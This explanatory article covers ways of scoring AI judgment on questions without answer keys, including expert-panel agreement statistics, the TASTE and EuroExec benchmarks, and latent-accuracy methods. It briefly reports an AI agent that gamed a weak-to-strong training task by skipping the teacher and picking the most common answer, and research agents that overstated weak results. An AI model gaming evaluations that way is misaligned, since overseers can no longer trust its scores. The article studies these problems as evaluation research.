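# Evaluating AI Judgment on Questions Whose Correct Answers Cannot Be Known

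## Why some questions have no answer key

Most tests of artificial intelligence work like a school exam. The people who build the test write questions, store the correct answers in an answer key, run the model, and report the share of its answers that match. People can supply a key for arithmetic, settled facts, and computer programs that either run or fail.

People also ask AI systems questions that nobody can mark against an answer key. A health ministry wants to know how many nurses the country will need in 2040, or a research director asks which of four proposals deserves funding. A philosophy student may want to know whether an argument for vegetarianism succeeds. No calculation or lookup settles these questions, so the system has to give a judgment, which may be a probability, a choice, a ranking or an evaluation. Some judgments are surely better than others, and anyone relying on an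 AI system would like to know how good its judgments are. Researchers have devised several ways to score them without a key, each of which needs something else to use as a standard.

### How an answer can be missing

Some questions have answers that only become known later. Nobody knows on the morning of an election who will win, but nearly everyone knows a week later, and anyone who kept a record can then score a forecaster who gave the winner an 80% chance. The ministry's question about nurses is also of this kind, but its answer will come too late to be useful for evaluating the model that made the forecast, which will be long out of use by 2040.

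Other questions have answers that nobody will ever learn. Suppose a government raises the minimum wage and unemployment then rises by one percentage point. Most people would say there is a fact about whether unemployment would have risen anyway, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had left the wage alone. Economists can estimate it by studying similar regions that kept the old wage, but the estimate then depends on a further judgment about which regions are similar.

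Most ethical questions have no answer key because there is no accepted way to settle them. Two philosophers can agree on every fact about how farmers raise and kill animals, know all the same arguments, and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. They may not even agree on what would show that one of them is mistaken. Philosophers also dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, so a scorer cannot assume that a correct but unknown answer exists.

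Practical questions tend to combine these problems. Whether a country should build nuclear power stations depends on what they will cost, which will be known only later, on what the country would build otherwise, which will never be observed, and on how much people now living owe to those who will inherit the waste.

A question without an answer key can also gain one. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the fluctuations in the number of primes obey a precise constraint, and for 167 years any mathematician who called the Riemann hypothesis true was making a judgment, however well informed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found together with its model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released it as roughly 17 million lines of code,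 and it was endorsed the next day by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, the bodies behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library. Anyone who had put a probability on the hypothesis can now check that estimate against the answer.

No human-readable version of the proof exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran past 250,000 pages. So a question can have an answer key even when nobody can explain in plain terms why the answer is correct. This question could gain a key because mathematicians had long agreed that a proof in which every step follows from the last would settle it. Ethics has no such agreement for a more capable machine to rely on.

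### Judgment apart from knowledge

An experiment from the summer of 2026 suggests that an AI system can know enough to judge well and still judge badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

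The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were very similar to those of the original authors. Human reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

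The agents had the criticism in front of them, so ignorance does not explain the result. They lacked a sense of when a problem is solved well enough and when to discard the work and start again, which they could not look up anywhere. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answer to the question in mind. But a second run on one of the papers, with a different company's model and software, reproduced nearly all of the failures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar divide in the agents that AI companies use internally. Those agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do markedly worse when the work needs strategic judgment.

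### Why safety research made the problem pressing

AI developers hope to hand a growing part of AI safety research to AI agents, because capable systems may arrive before a small number of human researchers can learn to make them safe. Handing over the work makes sense only if someone can tell good research from bad.

Some questions in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, do have answers that can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude looking for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as it could have done with the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and after five more days the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic had picked the problem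 because it has a single objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems are not nearly so neat. In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, again choosing ones that already had public benchmarks.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, hardly anyone could write down what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but people recognise one easily. The dangerous cases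 are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

Adding more judges helps when their errors are random, but when judges share a mistake, more of them will only repeat it. An AI system that learns from their approval will learn the mistake too, which is why Bowkis and colleagues expect automated safety research to contain errors that nobody detects. Scientists have shared mistakes before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. In safety research, the decisive experiment is often too dangerous to run. For example, testing whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance would require giving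 it that chance.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", they have to interpret results and argue about them, but they can keep testing their ideas with experiments and check each other's mathematical derivations. In conceptual research, they can do neither. They reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows whether it was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, but he also includes part of safety research, including building an overall case that a system is safe.

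Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but he does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and verify its mathematics. Futurism does count because, although the future will supply an answer, it is not available when someone has to evaluate the work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "conceptual reasoning" for questions with no practically verifiable answer, where one has to rely heavily on argument.

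Carlsmith thinks the human record of evaluating such work is fairly weak, citing widespread and stubborn disagreements. But he adds that philosophers who cannot agree on a conclusion often do agree, to a reasonable extent, on which papers are good and which objections are forceful. Several scoring methods depend on this agreement.

### Ground truth and what stands in for it

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, fixed independently of the people or models under test. For an election forecast, it is the vote count, not the opinion of ten political scientists on election morning, even if all ten turn out to be right. Where ground truth is missing, evaluators score a proxy, something measurable that takes the place of correctness. Safety researchers do this routinely. For example, Anthropic describes tools such as Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed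 to bring out bad behaviour, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated or made by another rater, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. Human judgment often falls short on reliability alone. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) opens with two doctors in one city who give identical patients different diagnoses. NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions.

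A measure can also be very reliable and still wrong. Suppose two panels of three people estimate, in 2026, what percentage of a country's electricity will come from solar power in 2040, and the figure turns out to be 30. The first panel's estimates are 48, 50 and 52, and the second's are 10, 30 and 50. The first panel is far more reliable because its estimates are close together, but each is wrong by about 20 points. The average squared error is 403 for the first panel and 267 for the second, so the first panel's members were less accurate on average.

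The squared error splits exactly into two parts. One comes from bias, the distance between the panel's average and the truth. The other comes from noise, the scatter of the members around their own average, measured by the standard deviation of their estimates. Each is squared before the two are added:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

This comes to 400 + 3 = 403 for the first panel and 0 + 267 = 267 for the second. Recruiting more people like those already on a panel would make its average steadier but would not change its bias. Because nobody can see the bias in 2026, an onlooker will be tempted to trust the first panel, despite its larger total, because its estimates are more tightly bunched.

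### Correspondence and coherence

Psychologists who study human judgment met a version of this problem decades ago. Kenneth Hammond argued that his colleagues were using two different standards, correspondence and coherence, often without noticing. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes the definitions from Hammond's 1996 book. Correspondence is how accurately a judgment matches the world, whether or not the person can justify it. Coherence is how well a person's judgments fit together by the rules of logic or probability, whether or not they are accurate. Hammond noted that a researcher can study coherence even where "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact", which makes coherence attractive for questions without an answer key.

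The same people can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Hammond thought humans often look irrational when researchers test their judgments for coherence, but well adapted when researchers test whether those judgments work in the world.

A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 40% chance of not winning has made a mistake that can be detected before the election. Probabilities of 70% and 30% are coherent, but so are 5% and 95%, so coherence shows little about whether a forecast is accurate. How closely coherence goes with correspondence, the fit between judgments and facts, seems to depend on the task. Among the studies that Dunwoody introduces, one found a strong correlation between measures of the two in golf putting, and another, on engineering decisions, argued that more coherence does not guarantee more correspondence. Dunwoody also proposed extending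 coherence to cover the fit between different people's judgments. Under that definition, agreement with experts is a form of coherence, even if it feels like a check against the facts.

### The scoring methods

The simplest method is to ask a panel of experts the same question and score the model by how close it comes to their answers. When no panel is trustworthy enough for this, statisticians can collect answers from many people or models and infer from the pattern of agreement who is probably accurate. Chatbot developers rely heavily on pairwise preference, in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers and many such choices are combined into a ranking. Organisers of forecasting tournaments record probabilities and later compare them with what happened. Researchers who cannot wait may ask a model to "forecast" past events it has not learned about, or score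 its forecasts against other people's. They can also check consistency by asking a model logically related questions and testing whether its answers can all be true together. Graders can mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion, usually against a written list of criteria. On disputed topics, experts can rate how much an objection weakens a position and see whether a model rates it the same way, without anyone having to decide whether the position is true.

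Only methods that use real outcomes directly test whether judgments match the facts. The others compare judgments with other judgments or with someone's standard of good reasoning, though any of these methods may still turn out to track the truth. Evaluators should ask of every method who can score well on it without judging well.

In Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct. It skipped the teacher and told the stronger model to pick whatever answer came up most often. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. They had chosen the task because success was easy to measure.

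## Agreement with a panel of experts

To score a model against a panel, the organisers first choose the experts, and the score depends on whom they choose. Each expert rates the same items without seeing the others' ratings or knowing who produced the items, so that nobody copies a respected colleague or marks an answer down because a machine wrote it. The organisers then measure how closely the experts agree, and if agreement is poor they may let the experts discuss the items and rate them again. They use the final ratings to set a reference label for each item, such as the majority's choice, and may discard items on which the experts remain divided. The model then rates the same items, and its score is the share of labels it matches.

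### Agreement beyond chance

High raw agreement can mean very little. Suppose two reviewers judge whether research plans deserve funding, and each says yes to 90% of them. If both ignored the plans and said yes at random at that rate, they would both say yes 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of plans by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

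kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 85% of plans, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each reviewer had said yes to only half the plans, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70. A model that says yes to every plan will match either reviewer 90% of the time, more often than the reviewers match each other, but its kappa is zero.

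The NeurIPS committees agreed on about 75% of papers, but their kappa was only about 0.33 because they would have agreed on 62.5% of decisions even if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random.

Kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works even when some ratings are missing, and it can count the difference between a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than the difference between a 1 and a 5.

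Counting agreement is harder when experts write comments, because two teachers can give the same advice in different words. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) showed experts three comments on the same piece of student work and asked them to pick the odd one out. They measured the similarity of two comments by how often experts picked the third when the two appeared together. Language models given the same task matched the experts' similarity rankings better than older measures based on shared words or topics did, with correlations 9–30% higher. Evaluators can use this measure to check whether a model's comments express the same ideas as the experts', even in different words.

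### How noisy labels set a ceiling

Even a perfect judge will not score 100% against labels that contain mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, each expert picks it 80% of the time, and the experts' mistakes are unrelated. Two experts will then agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If one expert's choices serve as the labels, a judge who always picks the better proposal will match 80% of them. A model can score higher than that only by luck or by learning the expert's mistakes.

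Organisers see the 68% and have to work back to the 80%. Under the same assumptions, if two experts agree at a rate A, the formula is:

ceiling = ½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

When experts agree only half the time, the ceiling on a judge's score is also 50%, and the labels are no better than coin flips. Using the majority view of three experts who are each right 80% of the time would raise the ceiling to about 90%. But the calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes increase their agreement, which raises the calculated ceiling, while a judge who answers those questions correctly is marked wrong.

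### TASTE

*TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published with Anthropic in August 2026, applied the method to choosing between research proposals, a skill that automated safety research would need. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.

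For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently. They then split into two pairs, discussed disagreements with their partner, and revised their own scores. Partners might come to agree only because one gave way to the other, so Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not discussed the question together.

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Keeping the experts apart prevents a forceful speaker from dominating. In the more recent IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates before and after a discussion, and the second estimates are averaged. Baig and colleagues used a procedure close to IDEA, though their final labels came from individuals.

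Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not. But the 68% comes from just 58 comparisons and was the highest of six combinations of confidence and stage, so some of the improvement may be luck.

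Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
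| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In conversation, experts can quickly correct a misreading or point out an earlier paper. They are less likely to settle disagreements about what future AI systems will do, or about how to weigh a project's novelty against its chance of being finished. Those two kinds of disagreement make up 44% of the total.

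To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the label. This gave them 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. If the labels and the other researchers' scores are equally noisy, the ceiling formula gives about 87%, so a model could beat the typical expert and still have room to improve.

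The 77% is uncertain. Most of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. When they chose at random which pairs to drop under the cap, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons favoured the proposal labelled worse.

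Nineteen models, released between October 2025 and July 2026, scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Fable 5). Only Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. Someone flipping a coin would reach 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so at least one of 19 such people would reach it about half the time. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

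The models were sensitive to things that should not have mattered. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by an average of up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model, and models that moved more tended to score worse. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on this consideration, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

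When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel, the models' answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' own preferences were almost unrelated to their answers about novelty. The models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but didn't give it weight when choosing between proposals.

### EuroExec

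A panel can also grade long written answers. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a Sovrano AI project, recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. The experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered every question. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, marked the checklist, and ranked the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if its average quality score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

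Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and Mistral Large came last with 18.4%. Experts also answered 33 questions they had written themselves, and graders who did not know the source judged 92.4% of these answers to be solutions.

The gap between 57% and 92% probably exaggerates the experts' advantage. Arnal and colleagues accepted a question only if a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points on its checklist. Its writer revised the question or checklist until that happened, which took about 30 attempts on average. The final questions were therefore chosen because an AI model did badly on them. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew exactly what a grader would look for.

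Two experts ranking the same answers agreed only weakly. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 for the experts' stated rankings, so, ignoring ties, they ordered two answers the same way about 67% of the time. Rankings derived from the checklists agreed somewhat better, at 0.43, perhaps because the experts were looking for the same specific points.

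Yet the order of the six models was very stable. About 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next with reasonable confidence, and the ten harshest graders produced the same order as the ten most lenient, except that the top two models were nearly tied. Random disagreement about individual answers cancels out over hundreds of questions, so a panel can rank models reliably even when its verdict on any one answer is uncertain, though any bias the graders share does not cancel out.

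When Arnal and colleagues gave the same grading task to another language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, its rankings agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. They warn against concluding that it was a better judge, because it scored the strongest models higher than the experts did and the weakest models lower. A more consistent judge can also agree more closely with each expert without understanding the answers any better, because a comparison between two experts includes the noise in both experts' judgments.

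### When more than one rating is reasonable

The ceiling calculation assumed that each item has one right rating and that disagreement comes from error. But suppose a proposal could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, and every expert would accept either. If the organisers demand a single number, half the experts may write 3 and half 4. The organisers will think their experts are unreliable, and if they settle on 4 as the label, they will mark down a model for answering 3, even though every expert would accept that rating.

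*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what happens when evaluators choose an LLM judge by its agreement with human raters on items that can have several correct ratings. The judge they selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one they would have selected by allowing for this. One remedy is to ask experts to mark every rating they would accept, then check whether the model's rating is among them. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues encouraged researchers to call two proposals roughly equal rather than force a choice. The two-point gap then removed the closest calls from the benchmark.

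### What the method rewards by mistake

A model can score perfectly by predicting what the panel will say, whether or not the panel is right. In the main TASTE test, models were instructed to predict a particular researcher's taste rather than use their own. Given examples of researchers' past ratings, models often relied on crude rules about which techniques each person liked. Asking the models for their own judgment instead changed the results unpredictably. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while others fell. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, also reached 62%, but its advantage largely disappeared when Baig and colleagues removed the four proposals that appeared most often.

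Experts can also be under pressure to conform. The TASTE instructions encouraged researchers to focus on preferences that an experienced colleague in the area would share, which gave anyone with an unusual but correct view a reason to leave it out. The proposals had also already been through a filter that favoured those resembling existing human-written ones. Baig and colleagues say this improved quality but reduced novelty.

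A panel whose members learned the subject in the same places contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. Quality Digest makes the same point about business forecasting, where closely linked forecasters give a decision-maker less information. If n experts have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is only as steady as that of this many independent experts:

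effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more experts from the same background would never raise that number above 3.4. All ten TASTE researchers came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation. Nobody knows how strongly their errors correlate, because measuring that would require the correct answers.

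Filtering creates a different problem. After discussion, the TASTE researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals written for the same question. They held 65 of these with strong confidence, and the scores differed by at least two points in only 19 of those 65. Keeping only these 19 was reasonable, since the unfiltered preferences agreed no better than chance and would have been useless as labels. But a model that did well on this 5% might be no help with the other 95%, where a research director would most want advice. Organisers can instead keep the disputed items and use statistical methods to weight some raters more than others, or ask experts to rate arguments instead of proposals, as in the LMCA dataset.

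### Agreement and truth

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement with other specialists in the field is a necessary condition of expertise. If two specialists examine the same case and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them has misjudged it, and an outsider cannot tell which.

For yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, the rate at which two experts agree sets an exact upper limit on their average accuracy. Whenever they disagree, one is right and the other wrong, so their average accuracy on those questions is 50%. If they agree on 53% of questions, the best they can average overall is 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. Low agreement therefore rules out high average accuracy, but experts can also agree on wrong answers, so meeting Einhorn's condition doesn't show that a panel is accurate.

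Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which recently turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems were hard. As Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced a method in October 2026 that breaks this limit, with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own. By late November there was a simpler refutation, according to Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

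Some experts had recorded what they expected. In a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Around 2024, his co-blogger Bill Gasarch drafted a post that called the Exponential Time Hypothesis "widely believed" and said the same of two other assumptions about how fast computers can solve particular problems. He published it in November 2026 as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, after AI systems had refuted all three. A fourth assumption he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true.

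These are two experts' accounts, not a survey, and opinion was less uniform than they might suggest. In *NP is Hard* (2018), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow reported that the theorist Ryan Williams put a 20% probability on P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. P = NP would make the Exponential Time Hypothesis false, so to be consistent Williams had to give the hypothesis at least a 20% chance of being false. Fortnow thought the probability of P = NP was close to zero.

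Gasarch's reasons for his belief show why counting experts would have been misleading. He pointed out that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, but said this was not mathematical evidence. Otherwise, he relied on his own opinion. Every other expert knew about the same failures, so a hundred of them agreeing would have been much weaker evidence than a hundred independent findings. Running the method OpenAI found on real computers could not have corrected them either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the method's fastest version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

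A 2024 benchmark that used the prevailing view as its label would have penalized a model for correctly doubting the hypothesis. But this does not make complexity theorists poor judges in general. Fortnow argued in 2018 that the vast majority of theorems in the field had turned out as experts expected, and that people who cite the surprises are cherry-picking.

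## Inferring accuracy from the pattern of answers

Using a panel's verdict as the standard requires trusting the panel. Statisticians can rely on less trust by treating every rater, whether expert or model, as fallible and estimating each rater's accuracy from how the answers agree and disagree. This method doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, but its estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

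### When a majority beats its members

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two research plans 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure rises to 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. If each of the three judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge and is right 35% of the time.

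Suppose each of the three judges is wrong on 30% of questions. If they always err together, their majority is right on 70%, no better than a single judge. Partly shared mistakes can lower the majority's accuracy further. Suppose any two judges are both wrong on 15% of questions, compared with 9% if their mistakes were unrelated. The majority's accuracy then depends on how the mistakes overlap. If every question that one judge gets wrong is also missed by exactly one other, two judges are wrong on 45% of questions and the majority is right on only 55%. But if all three are wrong together on 15% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 15%, the majority is right on 85%.

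### Working out who is accurate

Two raters' agreement rate reveals their accuracy only if they are equally good. With three raters, that assumption is unnecessary. Take yes-or-no questions, unrelated mistakes, and raters who are as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Call a rater's edge twice their accuracy minus 1, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect judge an edge of 1. Then for any two raters:

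2 × agreement rate − 1 = first rater's edge × second rater's edge

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two results that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's edge (twice A's accuracy minus 1). So A's edge is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The three raters would show the same agreement if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the calculation also assumes that raters usually do better than chance.

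In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, suited to problems such as several doctors classifying the same patients. It gives each rater a table of error rates, which records how often they give each answer when each category is the true one. If the true categories were known, anyone could count the errors, and if the error rates were known, anyone could work out the likely categories. Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between the two:

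1. Start by taking the share of raters who gave each answer as the probability that it is right.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates, using those probabilities in place of a key.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, which gives accurate raters more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In this small example, four reviewers say whether five plans deserve funding. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each reviewer has a single accuracy and that half of all plans deserve funding.

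| Plan | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Starting probability of yes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 93% |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 7% |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 80% |

Ann's answers have probabilities of 75%, 100%, 75%, 75% and 50% of being right, so her estimated accuracy is their average, 75%. Ben's is also 75%, Cal's is 65% and Dee's is 55%. The vote on plan 5 was tied. If the plan deserves funding, Ann and Ben were right and Cal and Dee were wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.35 × 0.45, or 0.089. If it does not, the probability of these answers is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.022. The chance that plan 5 deserves funding is therefore 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.022), or 80%.

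In the next round, Ann and Ben rise to 89%, while Cal falls to 63% and Dee to 43%. With further rounds, Ann and Ben approach 100% because they never disagree. They may be excellent reviewers. But if Ben copied Ann, only three people judged plan 5, and two of them said no. The table would look the same either way, so the procedure would still rate Ann and Ben as the most accurate.

Estimated accuracies can be turned into voting weights. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that when raters' mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for a rater's vote on a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% rater outvotes two 70% raters but not three.

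Ai and colleagues then estimated the accuracies of four language models, including GPT-4o, from their agreement alone. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, weighted voting scored 90.4% and simple majority voting 89.3%. The best single model scored 91.0%, but identifying it required the answer key. On questions where at least two of the models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17% to 25%.

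### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting raters does not help when the usually reliable ones make the same mistake as everyone else. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed also asking people to predict how others will answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen introduce the idea with a geometry puzzle in slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, although the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle was on the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who set it got it wrong.

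In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 70 answer 3 and 30 answer 4. Those who answer 3 don't see the trap, so they predict that 90% of people will answer 3 and 10% will answer 4. Those who answer 4 see the trap but expect most people to miss it, so they predict 75% for 3 and 25% for 4. The average prediction for 4 is 14.5% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25%), but 30% of people give that answer, which makes it "surprisingly popular". The answer 3 gets 70%, less than its average prediction of 85.5%. Choosing the answer that most exceeds its prediction therefore gives the correct answer, 4, even though most people answered 3.

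Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, turns the same idea into a score for each person. It has two parts:

score = log(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + a penalty for mistaken predictions

The average here is a geometric mean, which is 13.2% for the answer 4 and 85.2% for 3. With natural logarithms, the first part of the score is 0.82 for people who said 4 and −0.20 for people who said 3. The penalty is the average of log(predicted share / actual share), weighted by the actual shares. It is −0.01 for those who said 4 and −0.15 for those who said 3, so their totals are 0.82 and −0.35.

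Prelec showed that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. A person who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others suppose, because their own opinion is evidence that others lack. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them rationally.

Prelec's method can also pick out a fringe belief. Suppose 10% of people think a moon landing was faked. If they expect 15% to agree with them, and everyone else expects 5%, the average prediction is 6%. This is below the actual 10%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular. The method works when the people with unusual answers know something the others do not, but it doesn't separately test whether they do.

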